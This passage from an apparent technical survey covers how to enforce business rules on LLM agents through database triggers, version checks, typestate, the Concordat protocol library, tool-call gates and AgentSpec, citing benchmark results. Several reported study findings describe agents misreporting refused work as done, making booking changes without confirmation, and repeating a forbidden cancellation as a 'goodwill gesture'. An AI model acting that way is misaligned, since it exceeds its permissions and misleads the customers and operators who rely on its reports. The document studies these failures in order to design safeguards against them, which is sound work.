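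FlowGuard can enforce status rules only if they contain no loops. The refund rules have none, but letting a customer reopen a closed ticket creates one. The speed tests covered queries that read data, so they don't show whether FlowGuard would be faster than a trigger for status updates. The complaint about the complexity of triggers also seems weaker when the permitted status changes are stored in a table, because the trigger's code stays the same when the company changes its policy.

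### Two writers and one refund

Suppose that R-1042 is approved. An agent is about to pay it, while a manager who has noticed a problem is about to cancel it. Both moves are legal from "approved", but a paid refund must not become cancelled. If each program checks the rule itself, this can happen:

1. Both programs read the status "approved" and conclude that their move is legal.
2. The agent's program changes the status to "paid". The database locks the row until that transaction ends.
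3. The manager's program sends its own update and waits for the lock.
4. The agent's transaction commits. The manager's update goes ahead and overwrites "paid" with "cancelled".

PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation* page explains that, by default, a waiting update continues from the newly committed version of the row. The trigger therefore reads OLD.status as "paid", finds no permitted move from paid to cancelled, and rejects the manager's update with an error.

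A program can get similar protection by putting the expected status in its command:

```sql
UPDATE refunds SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE id = 'R-1042' AND status = 'approved';
```

After the wait, PostgreSQL rechecks the WHERE condition, finds "paid" and changes nothing. It reports zero changed rows instead of raising an error, so the program has to check the row count.

The database took the lock in step 2 automatically, but a program can lock the row earlier with `SELECT ... FOR UPDATE`, so that nobody else can change the refund between the program's read and its write. That suits a program that finishes in milliseconds. An agent might hold the lock while it reasons for a minute or waits an hour for a customer's reply, and the manager couldn't cancel the refund in the meantime.

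A version check gives each row a number that increases with every change. The program notes the number when it reads the refund, and its update goes through only if the number is still the same. The program doesn't hold a lock between the read and the update. In the example, the manager's program would have read version 17 and found version 18 when it tried to write.

PostgreSQL can also run the transactions as "serializable", which guarantees that those it commits have the same effect as running them one at a time in some order. If it can't guarantee this, it cancels one of them with error code 40001. This code means that transactions conflicted, not that one broke a company rule, so the tool should retry the whole transaction itself before reporting a problem to the model.

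### Rules that involve several records

To check the transition rule, a trigger reads only one refund and a short list of transitions that rarely changes. A limit of three approved claims a year is harder to enforce because the trigger has to count other rows. Suppose a customer has two approved claims, and two agents each approve another at the same moment. Neither trigger can read the other transaction's uncommitted change, so both count two existing claims and allow the new one, which leaves the customer with four.

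Kalumin and Deshpande (2026), in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, describe the same problem with identity numbers that must be unique across several tables. Their remedies are to run all the transactions involved as serializable or to make them take a common lock. For the claims limit, the trigger could lock the customer's row before counting claims. The second approval would then wait, count three claims and fail. Because the trigger takes the lock, the limit does not depend on agents doing so.

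In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested a lock of this kind. One program tried to delete a stored file while another was recording that it still needed the file. A check without the lock allowed the bad deletion in all 100 overlapping trials, and a check with the lock allowed none. The lock added about 0.2 milliseconds to a typical deletion.

Kalumin and Deshpande argue in an October 2026 paper that databases should enforce far more rules of this sort. The SQL standard has included a command for them, CREATE ASSERTION, since 1992. The only major database they know of that supports it is Oracle 26ai, with significant limitations. Checking such rules was slow, so companies moved them into application code, which programmers at least reviewed and maintained. An agent may now write a database command for a single task and discard it, and a rule that exists only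 in that command disappears with it. Kalumin and Deshpande accept that a shared layer in front of the database could hold the rules instead, if every write had to go through it.

### Can the model write the check itself?

Kalumin and Deshpande tested whether listing the rules in the prompt would be enough. They chose six rules for a university-style database, such as a limit of five advisees per instructor, and wrote an insert or update scenario for each. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra each wrote the SQL for every scenario five times without the rules in the prompt and five times with all six listed, for a total of 60 trials per condition.

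Without the rules, all 60 commands contained no checks. This isn't very surprising, since nobody had told the models about the limit on advisees and it wasn't in the database's definition. The trials with the rules are more informative:

| What the SQL did when the prompt listed the rules | Trials |
|---|---|
| Skipped a forbidden write without raising an error | 40 |
| Checked first and raised an error | 15 |
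| Made no check | 4 |
| Nothing (the response was empty) | 1 |

Of the 60 responses, 55 included some kind of check. The models had more trouble reporting rejections and handling concurrent writes. In 40 cases the rejection was silent, so a program that didn't count the changed rows would treat the write as successful. Many of the checks could also fail when two writers acted at once. Only one response used serializable transactions with retries, the general solution in PostgreSQL. Another instead locked seven of the database's eight tables to insert one row.

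Kalumin and Deshpande classified the SQL by reading it, so the study didn't measure how often records were corrupted. It also didn't test status changes, which need a much simpler check than rules that span several tables. A model might well add `AND status = 'approved'` reliably when told to.

They also tried to show that enforcement in the database needn't be slow. Their prototype keeps a compact index of the facts needed for each rule, such as how many contributions a person has made. In one test, each person could contribute to at most 20 items and each item could have at most 10 contributors. With 256 concurrent clients, PostgreSQL handled 91,900 inserts a second without checking these limits, 42,800 with triggers that queried the tables and 88,100 with the index. The triggers ran at the default isolation level, where simultaneous writes could still break the limits.

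The prototype doesn't yet impose a hard limit because it works only if each writer calls special functions along with its normal commands. An agent that sent a plain INSERT would bypass it. The slower trigger is therefore the better choice today for a company that handles refunds, especially since few refund desks process tens of thousands of records a second.

### Data that changes while the agent is thinking

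A version check stops an agent from acting on old information, but it can also reject an action that is still legal. If a colleague adds a note to R-1042 while the agent prepares to pay it, the version number goes up and the check rejects the payment. The transition trigger would allow the payment because the status is still "approved".

Zheng and colleagues measured this difference in a study first released in September 2026 and revised in November. They used sixteen IT operations, such as restarting a failed job or granting a role, and created two kinds of race for them. In one kind, another writer made the agent's action unsafe just before it took effect. In the other, the writer changed something harmless. Scripted actions then ran against PostgreSQL with different checks:

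| Check at the time of the write | Harmless races that it blocked | Unsafe writes, all trials | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.5% | 0.22 ms |
| Nothing has changed anywhere | 100% | 0% | 0.13 ms |
| This row's version is the same | 80% | 0% | 0.10 ms |
| The conditions for the action still hold | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 0.68 ms |

Of the 1,600 harmless races, 1,280 changed the row's version, and the version check blocked exactly those. The resulting 80% depends on the mixture of races tested, so it doesn't estimate how often the check would get in the way at a real company. In separate timed runs with sixteen busy writers and a 0.3-second pause before each action, the check needlessly blocked between 4.8% and 45.5% of all attempts, depending on how many of the other writers' changes were harmless.

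In the timed runs, writing without another check was unsafe in up to 66% of attempts. When the program read the record again just before writing, the rate was at most 0.2%, even though the check and the write were still separate steps. This method had seemed useless in the forced races because they always placed the change in the tiny gap between those steps. A company with little traffic would therefore get most of the protection from any fresh check, but would still need the database to close the remaining gap.

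Checking only the listed conditions misses hazards that nobody listed. The researchers added five hazards that their conditions didn't mention, such as an expired approval, and the condition check let all five through. The version check caught three, because those hazards had changed the row. Suppose the fraud team adds a "suspected fraud" mark to R-1042, but nobody has added that mark to the trigger. The trigger would allow the payment, while a version check would stop it and make the agent read the refund again. For large payments, a company might reasonably accept some unnecessary blocks in return for this extra protection.

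The source of the version number matters too. In another part of the study, three small open models proposed the actions and supplied the number of the version they had read. When the check used the model's number, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Phi-4-mini's number differed from the one it had been shown in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes happened to match the new version. When the software recorded the version itself, there were no unsafe writes.

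Finally, Zheng and colleagues compared what agents did after a block that was justified, so that trying again was always wrong. Four small models each received several versions of the rejection:

| Content of the rejection | Agents that tried the same action again |
|---|---|
| The version changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The version changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
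| A condition failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed and the value found | 1.6% |

The database would have blocked the repeated attempts too, so the error message affected how much effort was wasted, not safety. But a good message is easy to write. "Refund R-1042 cannot go from requested to paid" includes the current status and the failed rule, which "update rejected" leaves out. Larger models may need less help from the message.

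### When one permitted change causes others

Besides rejecting changes, triggers can respond to a permitted change by updating other records, and those updates can set off more triggers in a cascade. In an example from a University of Edinburgh handout, marking an order as final makes the database create an invoice due seven days later. A refund could work similarly. When it becomes "paid", one trigger might mark the order as returned, which might then cause another to cancel the warranty.

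If the whole cascade runs inside one transaction, a hard limit on any of the tables can still stop it. Suppose the company forbids cancelling a warranty while a repair is in progress. The trigger on the warranty table raises an exception, and the database also undoes the return and the refund's new status. The agent gets an error about a warranty it never mentioned, but the records remain consistent. However, business platforms often run follow-up work in a separate job after the refund has committed, and an error in that job can't undo the refund.

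An agent that sees only the result of its own call may not know about any of this. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this problem, built in ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage IT requests, equipment and staff accounts. The copy of ServiceNow used had more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows. In 50 of the 234 tasks, an agent must carry out a series of actions, 13 on average, without breaking a stated constraint. The others test whether models can recognise violations or predict how actions and database changes are related.

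In one example, an agent has to assign two pieces of equipment to an employee who already has three. The employee's clearance level is just high enough for both. The first assignment gives the employee a fourth item, which triggers a hidden workflow that lowers the employee's clearance by one level. The second assignment is now forbidden, but the agent has no information about the change and makes it anyway. Another workflow then removes equipment that the employee is no longer cleared to hold. The agent receives a success message for each call and reports that it has finished.

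The researchers ran the 50 tasks with ordinary tool responses, and again with audit logs that listed each relevant change to the database, including those made by workflows. The results are from early 2026:

| Model | Completed, tool responses only | Completed without breaking a constraint | Completed, with audit logs | Completed without breaking a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
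| Gemini-3-Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Sonnet-4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Opus-4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.1's 2% is a single task out of 50, so the differences between models in that column mean little. The improvement with audit logs is more convincing because it appears for all four models. The logs also raised costs, for instance from $1.79 to $3.60 per task for Sonnet-4.5. Even with them, agents mostly failed to keep track of what had changed, and none recognised the tasks that were impossible within the constraints.

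To make the tasks difficult, experts studied the hidden workflows and designed sequences of actions that would lead to violations, and the prompts told agents to follow those sequences closely. The percentages therefore don't indicate how often an agent would break a rule in ordinary office work. The models also date from 2025. The study is better evidence that a success message can be very misleading on a system with many automatic rules.

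ServiceNow didn't enforce the ten constraints in the test. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a company could add rules to enforce them, but argue that this can be expensive and that the constraints may be temporary or apply only in some cases. That seems too pessimistic for several of the constraints. Enforcing a limit of three active incidents per user requires a count, and enforcing a ban on giving equipment to someone with too low a clearance requires comparing two current values. A trigger could have rejected the second assignment in the example.

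But it would have allowed the first change, because the employee's clearance was still high enough when the agent made it. Another constraint on the list forbids moving a user to a different group if they would lose clearance and have to give up equipment as a result. To enforce that constraint, software has to work out the effects of the other rules before it accepts the change.

Kalumin and Deshpande suggest letting agents test a transaction without committing it. A tool can already do this for ordinary triggers by making the change, reading the affected records and rolling everything back. The agent could then find out, before anyone lost any equipment, that a fourth item would lower the employee's clearance. The test wouldn't reveal the effects of workflows that start only after the change commits, as some in ServiceNow do.

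## Typestate: offering the agent only the operations its current state allows

A database trigger acts only after a program has attempted a forbidden update. Programmers can also write software in which the forbidden operation doesn't exist, so an unapproved refund has no "pay" operation to call. Programming-language researchers developed this approach, called typestate, for ordinary code in the 1980s, and a few recent systems apply it to the list of tools an agent receives.

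### States as types

In most programming languages, a type determines which operations a piece of data permits. A program can read from a file but can't divide by one. Reading works only while the file is open, though, and an ordinary type doesn't record whether it is. *Typestate* (Strom and Yemini, 1986) added a property that does. An object's typestate determines which of its type's operations are allowed at a particular point in the program. The compiler, which translates source code into a program that can run, follows each variable through the code and reports any operation that the variable's state doesn't allow. If one branch of the code verifies a refund and another doesn't, the compiler treats the refund as unverified where the branches meet. The idea began as a security measure at IBM. *Mechanisms for Compile-Time Enforcement of Security* (Strom, 1983) described a compiler that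 guaranteed a permitted order of operations on every path through a program.

Few mainstream languages track typestate directly, but programmers can imitate it by giving each state its own type. Google's *Typestate Pattern* (2025), a lesson in a course on the Rust language, teaches this technique. Part of the refund process might look like this in Rust:

```rust
pub struct Requested { id: String }
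pub struct Verified  { id: String }
pub struct Approved  { id: String }
pub struct Paid      { id: String }
pub struct Cancelled { id: String }

impl Requested {
    pub fn verify(self) -> Verified { Verified { id: self.id } }
}
impl Verified {
    pub fn approve(self) -> Approved { Approved { id: self.id } }
}
impl Approved {
    pub fn pay(self) -> Paid { Paid { id: self.id } }
    pub fn cancel(self) -> Cancelled { Cancelled { id: self.id } }
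}
```

Only an `Approved` refund has a `pay` function. The `id` field is private, so code elsewhere in the program can't create an `Approved` refund directly and has to call `verify` and `approve`. Two mistakes then fail before the program ever runs:

```rust
requested.pay();     // error: no method named `pay` found for struct `Requested`

let paid = approved.pay();
approved.cancel();   // error: use of moved value: `approved`
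```

The second error comes from Rust's ownership rules. As Rust Embedded's *Typestate Programming* explains, a function that changes the state can consume the old object, so the program can't use it again.

The compiler checks only the code it compiles. A program that loads R-1042 from a database must read the status and create a value of the matching type, and if it always creates an `Approved` value, the compiler won't report an error. The compiler also can't stop two programs from making conflicting changes to the same refund, so the company would still need the trigger.

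Session types apply a similar discipline to messages between programs. *Correctly Communicating Software* (2024) credits Kohei Honda with the idea, which dates from 1993. A session type lists the messages that one party sends and receives, in order, with branches where someone has a choice. For a refund claim, writing ! for send and ? for receive, the two sides might be:

- Customer: !claim . &{?paid . end, ?denied . end}
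- Shop: ?claim . ⊕{!paid . end, !denied . end}

The symbol ⊕ marks a choice this party makes, and & marks a choice it must be ready to receive. The two lines are duals, so every send in one is a receive in the other. According to *On the Monitorability of Session Types, in Theory and Practice (Extended Version)* (2021), if both programs match their types, neither gets an unexpected message or stops while the other is waiting.

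### When the agent writes code for a compiler

A compiler needs a program to read, and an agent that calls tools doesn't have one, because it picks each call after seeing the result of the last. A customer's next message may change the agent's plan, and no compiler can inspect a model's weights to find out which calls it might make.

The agent can instead write a short program and submit it for checking. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built in Scala. A programmer leaves a gap in the code, with a task in plain English and the type of result required. When the running program reaches the gap, a model writes code to fill it, and the compiler checks that code as if a programmer had typed it there. If the compiler finds an error, none of the new code runs, and the model receives the error messages and tries again.

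In one example, the model must subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as a number. It writes one line that subtracts 50 and another that returns a sentence. The sentence has the wrong type, so the compiler rejects both lines and the balance stays at 100. An agent that took the same two steps as separate tool calls would have changed the balance before the second step failed.

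Tools in LACUNA are ordinary functions, and the model's code can use only those visible at the gap. If a company defined each refund state as a separate type, code that tried to pay an unapproved refund wouldn't compile. But Scala, unlike Rust, normally lets code keep using an old object after a state change, so the payment function would still have to guard against paying the same refund twice.

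Zhao and colleagues warn that "Well-typed is not correct." If an airline's cancellation function accepts any reservation, a program that cancels a non-refundable ticket will still compile. To prevent this, the airline would have to write a function that accepts only a `Cancellable` reservation, and let the software create one only after checking the fare and the time of booking.

The models also had trouble writing Scala. On *τ²-Bench*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues describe the two as "on par", though the 14-point gap suggests otherwise. The compiler rejected 22.4% of the programs DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote for the retail tasks. For Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, it rejected only 3.2% on retail but 89% on telecom, where most of the model's turns made no progress. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models have seen less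 Scala than Python in training. Both models are small, and a model that programs better would probably have less trouble.

### Concordat's protocols

Most agents call tools live, so their calls have to be checked during the conversation. Session-type researchers had the same problem with programs that a compiler couldn't check. In *Session Types Go Dynamic or How to Verify Your Python Conversations*, Neykova (2013) turned the protocol into a state machine that inspected each message as it passed. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) does something comparable for a language model and its tools.

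Concordat is a Python library. It defines a protocol as P = (S, A, s₀, F, δ), which has the same five parts as the refund state machine, except that δ replaces the list of triples. For a state s and an action a, δ(s, a) is the set of states to which the action may lead. The actions available in a state are those for which δ has an entry:

allowed(s) = {a : δ(s, a) is defined}

An action can have several possible results. Verification, for example, might lead to "verified" or "denied", depending on what the tool returns.

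Developers don't write δ themselves. They write an agent as a Python class and label each function with the state in which it is legal and the state that follows. A refund agent without cancellation could look like this:

```python
class RefundAgent(Agent):
    final = {"paid", "denied"}

    @tool(when="requested", then={True: "verified", False: "denied"})
    def verify(self, receipt_id: str) -> bool: ...

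    @human(when="verified", approve="approved", reject="denied")
    def approve(self, amount: float) -> str: ...

    @tool(when="approved", then="paid")
    def pay(self) -> str: ...
```

Concordat builds the protocol from these labels and accepts the class only if it meets five conditions:

- The protocol has at least one final state.
- Final states allow no actions.
- Every permitted action leads to at least one state.
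- Some path leads from the starting state to every other state.
- Some path leads from every state to a final state.

The last condition rules out dead ends. If the company added an "on hold" status with no way out, Concordat would reject the class and name the faulty state. But it checks only that the class defines a path out. If the only exit from "on hold" is a manager's decision and the manager never decides, the refund stays on hold.

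On each turn, Concordat computes allowed(s) and gives the model only those tools. While R-1042 is at "requested", the model gets `verify` but not `pay`. If it still calls `pay`, perhaps by guessing the name, Concordat returns an error before any of the function's code runs, and the state doesn't change. Concordat also turns off parallel tool calls, since both calls would be based on the state before either had run.

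In Sikaroudi's first live run, a model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on the list. Sikaroudi then added a note to the instructions saying that tools appear step by step, and listed the currently available actions at the end of each result. Manus, a company that makes a general-purpose agent, reports a similar problem and advises developers not to change the list during a task. Tool definitions usually sit near the start of the model's input, so changing them also forces the system to reprocess everything that follows. Manus keeps the full list in place and uses a state machine to stop the model from generating the names of unavailable tools.

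### Human steps and inherited protocols

In the refund class, the model can request `approve`, but an approver function supplied by the company's own software makes the decision. Approval and rejection lead to different states. In some workflow engines, an agent with the right identifiers could send its own approval. The approver function prevents this, provided that the agent can't reach whatever the function listens to. Concordat doesn't yet keep a session after the program stops running, so a refund that waits a week for a manager's answer still needs a workflow engine.

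Companies often start from a standard agent and adapt it for each department. In Python, a new class can inherit everything from its parent and add functions of its own, which might include a shortcut from "requested" to "paid". Concordat looks for such shortcuts when a developer defines the new class. It accepts the child class C of a parent P if both of these hold:

- Every final state of C is also a final state of P.
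- Take any sequence of actions that C permits, and delete the actions that P doesn't have. P must permit what remains, and whenever C enters one of P's states, P must be able to be in that state at the same point.

To test this, the library explores every state the child can reach and tracks K, the set of states the parent could be in at that point. For an action that both classes share, the library updates K by the parent's rules, and the check fails if the parent doesn't allow the action. An action that only the child has leaves K unchanged. Whenever the child enters a state that the parent also has, that state must be in K.

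Suppose a department adds `instant_refund`, which goes from "requested" to "paid". The walk starts with q = requested and K = {requested}. The parent has no such action, so K stays the same, but the child is now at "paid", which isn't in K. Concordat rejects the class and prints the route the parent requires. If the department instead added a fraud check between verification and approval, its class would pass. The check would move the child to a new state, "screened", while K stayed at {verified}, and the parent allows approval from "verified". The library also requires a human step in the parent to remain a human step in the child.

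This catches shortcuts that show up in the states. A developer could still add a `goodwill_credit` function that sends the customer money and leaves the refund at "verified". The walk would miss this because it compares only the names of states and actions, not what the functions do. It would also miss a child class that replaces `verify` with a version that always returns true.

### The airline test under pressure

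Sikaroudi tested Concordat on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench. Under the airline's policy, the agent must describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. For this rule, Concordat used a protocol with only two working states, "chatting" and "confirmed". Lookup tools were available in both states, but tools that change the database were available only in "confirmed". A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moved the conversation to "confirmed", and any other customer message moved it back to "chatting".

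With τ-bench's usual polite customers, Claude Haiku 5.5 never broke the rule, and it passed 44 of the 50 tasks both with and without Concordat. Sikaroudi then told the simulated customers to be in a hurry. The first time the agent asked them to confirm a change, they told it to get on with it, complaining that they had already explained what they wanted. They said "yes" only if the agent asked again.

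| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

The standard agent often took the complaint as permission. In one gpt-4.1 run, a customer wanted to downgrade a family's flights and answered the request for confirmation with the scripted complaint. The standard agent made a new booking nobody had asked for, then changed the original one, and failed the task. The Concordat agent explained that it needed a clear "yes", got one and made the single correct change.

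Such harm was not typical, though. In the first Haiku run, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still earned full reward because the booking ended up as the customer wanted. Sikaroudi concludes that the benchmark overlooks violations, which is true of this rule. Many people would accept "just do it" as consent, but the airline's policy is stricter, so these are real instruction violations. However, the results don't show that 29 customers got something they hadn't agreed to.

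The Concordat agent was certain to record zero violations, because the software that unlocked its tools and the software that counted violations used the same test for "yes". The informative results are the number of tasks passed and the standard agent's violations, most of which Sikaroudi checked by reading the customer's message. The difference in tasks passed was not statistically significant for either model, but with so few runs a modest loss could easily go undetected.

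Haiku seemed to perform worse with Concordat. It failed 13 task-runs that it had passed without Concordat, and passed 6 that it had failed without it. In 11 of the 13 failures, the agent gave up after repeated refusals and transferred the customer to a human. Sikaroudi then added three sentences to the instructions, telling the agent that a complaint was no reason for a transfer and that it should restate the change and ask again. With these sentences, the gpt-4.1 agent transferred fewer customers than the standard agent, 7 against 11. The model and the instructions changed together, so this result doesn't show how much the new sentences helped.

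A keyword is also an unreliable sign of consent. As Sikaroudi points out, "yes, but not that one" would unlock the tools. So would a "yes" to an unrelated question, and every tool that changes the database then stays available until the customer writes again. The agent could describe one change, get a "yes" and make another. The keyword check can also be too strict. Two of gpt-4.1's recorded violations followed a customer's "go ahead", which a clerk might reasonably accept. A button that names the exact change and unlocks only that change would solve most of these problems, and Sikaroudi recommends a button for real use.

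The study has other weaknesses. The test covered one airline and one rule, a usage quota cut some of the Haiku runs short, and the customers were language models following a script. The protocol also didn't include the airline's rules on who may cancel, so a customer who said "yes" could still get a cancellation the airline forbids.

### Whether a shorter list helps the agent choose

In Sikaroudi's first pressure run with Haiku, the model tried to change a booking before a "yes" only once, and Concordat blocked that call. The rest of the time, it worked with the tools it had. This suggests that a shorter tool list avoids failed attempts, but it doesn't show that the agent chooses better among the remaining tools.

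Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolMenuBench*, tested that on simulated office tasks, such as finding a calendar event and then updating it. Seven models worked from collections of 25, 100 or 250 tools, most of them decoys. The benchmark varied which tools the models could see at each step:

| Tools shown | Average number shown | Premature calls per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 125 | 0.04 | 32.1% |
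| Those whose preconditions held | 26 | 0.00 | 24.0% |
| Only those needed next | 1 | 0.00 | 85.7% |

Hiding tools whose preconditions didn't hold eliminated premature calls, which were rare to begin with, but the models completed fewer tasks. About 26 tools remained, and most were allowed in the current state but didn't help with the task. The high score in the last row is less impressive than it looks because the software knew the goal of each task and usually showed the model only one tool.

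A refund desk is unlikely to have 26 legal decoys, so the drop from 32.1% to 24.0% may not carry over. The desk also can't use the approach in the last row, because the company permits verify, deny and cancel from the "requested" state, and picking the one "needed next" would mean deciding the customer's claim.

### Showing, telling and refusing

Instead of taking tools away, a company could tell the agent what state the record is in. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, September 2026) compared several ways of using this information. In the main experiment, an agent ran a purchasing project with steps such as requesting quotes and choosing a vendor. Over 44 turns, a simulated user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and mentioned finished ones again. The agent had to carry out each eligible step once and leave the others alone, and a single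 mistake failed the episode.

Some agents had only the conversation to go on. Others also saw an accurate checklist. A third group instead got a direct instruction each turn, for instance that the requested step was already done. The last group got the instruction and also faced a gate that refused any step the state didn't allow. These are the success rates for projects with ten steps, with 128 episodes in each cell:

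| What the agent had | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| Accurate checklist | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| Direct instruction | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| Instruction and gate | 98% | 98% | 95% |

The checklist often failed to stop the agent. In one episode, the checklist marked a step as done, and the model acknowledged this in its reply but then repeated the step. Direct instructions worked better but were fragile. Moving them from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers usually put standing rules, cut the success rate of Qwen3-235B without reasoning from 84% to 39%.

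The contrast in the table is somewhat too large. To carry out a step, the agent wrote a code in its reply, and the main scoring counted a code even when the agent quoted it while refusing. Without those cases, Qwen3-235B without reasoning scores 50%, 79%, 90% and 98% from top to bottom, so the checklist looks much more useful. The gate's row is also weak evidence about the agent because, according to Zhang and colleagues, a program that blindly attempted every request would succeed in at least 99% of episodes behind the same gate.

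They then took the idea to the airline tasks of *τ²-Bench*, with rules that a model had compiled from the airline's policy. Every agent could read the policy, and Qwen3-235B completed 100 runs in each condition:

| What happened around a forbidden change | Forbidden changes made | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 | 39% |
| The agent saw the relevant state beforehand | 4 | 52% |
| The software refused once but accepted an identical repeat | 8 | 49% |
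| The software always refused | 0 | 54% |

Showing the agent the state prevented most of the violations here, and the last three pass rates are too close to rank. A company that can tolerate an occasional bad cancellation might do only that, but the overridable refusal illustrates why others should do more. In one run, the customer mentioned a colleague's verbal promise, and the agent repeated the forbidden cancellation as a "goodwill gesture".

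The gate's benefit depended on how often the model made forbidden changes without it. Qwen3.6-35B made only 7 in 200 ungated runs, and adding a gate had no clear effect on its pass rate. Most of its wrong changes were of a kind the policy allowed but had a wrong detail, such as the flight or payment method.

Refusing operations can also do harm when the software is wrong about the state. In the purchasing project, Zhang and colleagues deliberately corrupted the gate's records. With about 0.8 errors per episode, success fell from 98% to 72%, and with 6.5 errors, it fell to 6%. On another benchmark, PM-Bench, the agent had to notice in a short story when a planned task was due. No status field records when a task is due, so a model had to judge it. For Qwen3.6-35B, a gate based on this judgement refused about 22 choices per run, 17 of them correct, and the agent did worse than with no help.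 Tracking a refund's status is closer to the purchasing steps, while judging a claim's credibility is closer to PM-Bench.

Zhang and colleagues tested a gate that refused an action after the agent had chosen it, but they didn't test withholding the tool. No study has yet compared the two for the same model and task. One of their findings supports withholding. When the gate refused Qwen3.6-35B's steps and reported this only on the next turn, 70 of 86 refusals came with a reply that presented the work as done. When it reported the refusal in the same turn, none of 89 did. An agent that isn't offered the tool has no refused call to misreport, though it could still tell a customer that it had paid a refund when it hadn't.

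A tool list can also go out of date. Concordat keeps the state in its own session and updates that state as the agent acts. If a manager cancels R-1042 in another program, the session stays at "approved" and still offers `pay`, so the payment function has to read the status from the database again when it runs.

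## Checks on each proposed action against the current record

A company can't always change the payment function or add a trigger to the database, since both may belong to a software vendor. It can still check each tool call on its way from the model to the tool. A gate is a deterministic program that does this, allowing or rejecting the call before it runs. Reddy and colleagues define a gate as a function of the tool's name, the arguments and the current state of the database:

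g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

The gate reads the database but never writes to it, and it makes no calls to a language model.

### A gate for refunds

For the refund company, a gate needs the eight permitted moves and a few lines of Python:

```python
NEXT = {
    "requested": {"verified", "denied", "cancelled"},
    "verified":  {"approved", "denied", "cancelled"},
    "approved":  {"paid", "cancelled"},
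    "paid": set(), "denied": set(), "cancelled": set(),
}

def refund_gate(tool, args, db):
    if tool != "set_status":
        return "allow", None
    old, new = db.status(args["refund"]), args["new"]
    if new in NEXT[old]:
        return "allow", None
    options = ", ".join(sorted(NEXT[old])) or "none"
    return "reject", (f"{args['refund']} is {old} and cannot become {new}. "
                      f"Permitted next: {options}.")
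```

Suppose that R-1042 is at "requested" and an impatient customer has persuaded the agent to pay it:

1. The model writes `set_status(refund="R-1042", new="paid")`.
2. The program around the model passes the tool's name and arguments to the gate before running anything.
3. The gate looks up R-1042 and finds "requested". "Paid" isn't among the statuses that may follow.
4. The gate returns "reject", so the program never runs `set_status` and the refund stays as it was.
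5. The program puts the gate's message where the tool's result would have gone: "R-1042 is requested and cannot become paid. Permitted next: cancelled, denied, verified."
6. The model reads the message and writes its next step. It might check the receipt, explain the delay to the customer or try the same call again.

This gate checks only `set_status`, so any other tool that moves money needs its own gate. A trigger or version check behind the gate, where the company can add one, would also catch changes made between the gate's lookup and the tool's write.

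Some commercial gates don't read the record. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes rules for AgentCore, its platform for running agents. In its example, only a user called John may process refunds, and only up to $500. The conditions can use the call's arguments and the user's login token, but not the refund's status, so a rule like this could enforce the $500 limit but not the transition table. Such rules are also easy to get slightly wrong. The example's stated limit is "$500 or less", but its code requires an amount below 500, so John can't process a refund of exactly $500.

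### AgentSpec's triggers, predicates and enforcement

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, proposed a small language for writing such checks. Each rule has a trigger, which is the event that activates it, a list of predicates to test, and an enforcement action. In their example, an agent is about to transfer money. If the recipient isn't a family member, the software pauses and the user has to confirm. A refund rule could look like this:

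```
rule @no_unapproved_payment
trigger set_status
check
    new_status_is_paid
    !refund_is_approved
enforce
    stop
end
```

A rule is a triple (η, P, E) of an event, a set of predicates and a sequence of enforcement actions. A developer writes each predicate as an ordinary function that returns true or false. The agent violates the rule if η occurs while every predicate in P is true.

AgentSpec offers four enforcement actions. `stop` ends the agent's task, `user_inspection` waits for a person's decision, `invoke_action` runs an action the developer has chosen in advance, and `llm_self_examine` reports the violation to the model so it can plan something else. `stop` is harsher than the refund gate, which blocks one call and lets the agent carry on. `llm_self_examine` is a much weaker limit, because the model chooses the replacement action.

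An action that triggers no rule goes ahead, so AgentSpec, unlike the transition table, requires whoever writes the rules to foresee each bad action.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a simulated household robot, among other agents. They gave the robot dangerous instructions, such as to pour water on a laptop, from ten categories. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the instructions in a category. With rules, it carried out none, which isn't very surprising, since the researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% with the rules.

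Their test on a coding agent provides more evidence about unnecessary blocks. Across 25 types of risky instruction, the agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run. If the rules had used `stop` instead of inspection, about one in six blocks would have been unnecessary.

A later study, *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), used AgentSpec as a baseline with three rules covering file deletion, sending data out and access to system files. The study looked for failures such as an agent rewriting its own goal, which none of these rules describes.

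### When the gate itself fails

A gate can crash, lose its connection to the database or receive an argument it can't read. When this happens, a gate that fails open allows the call, and one that fails closed rejects it.

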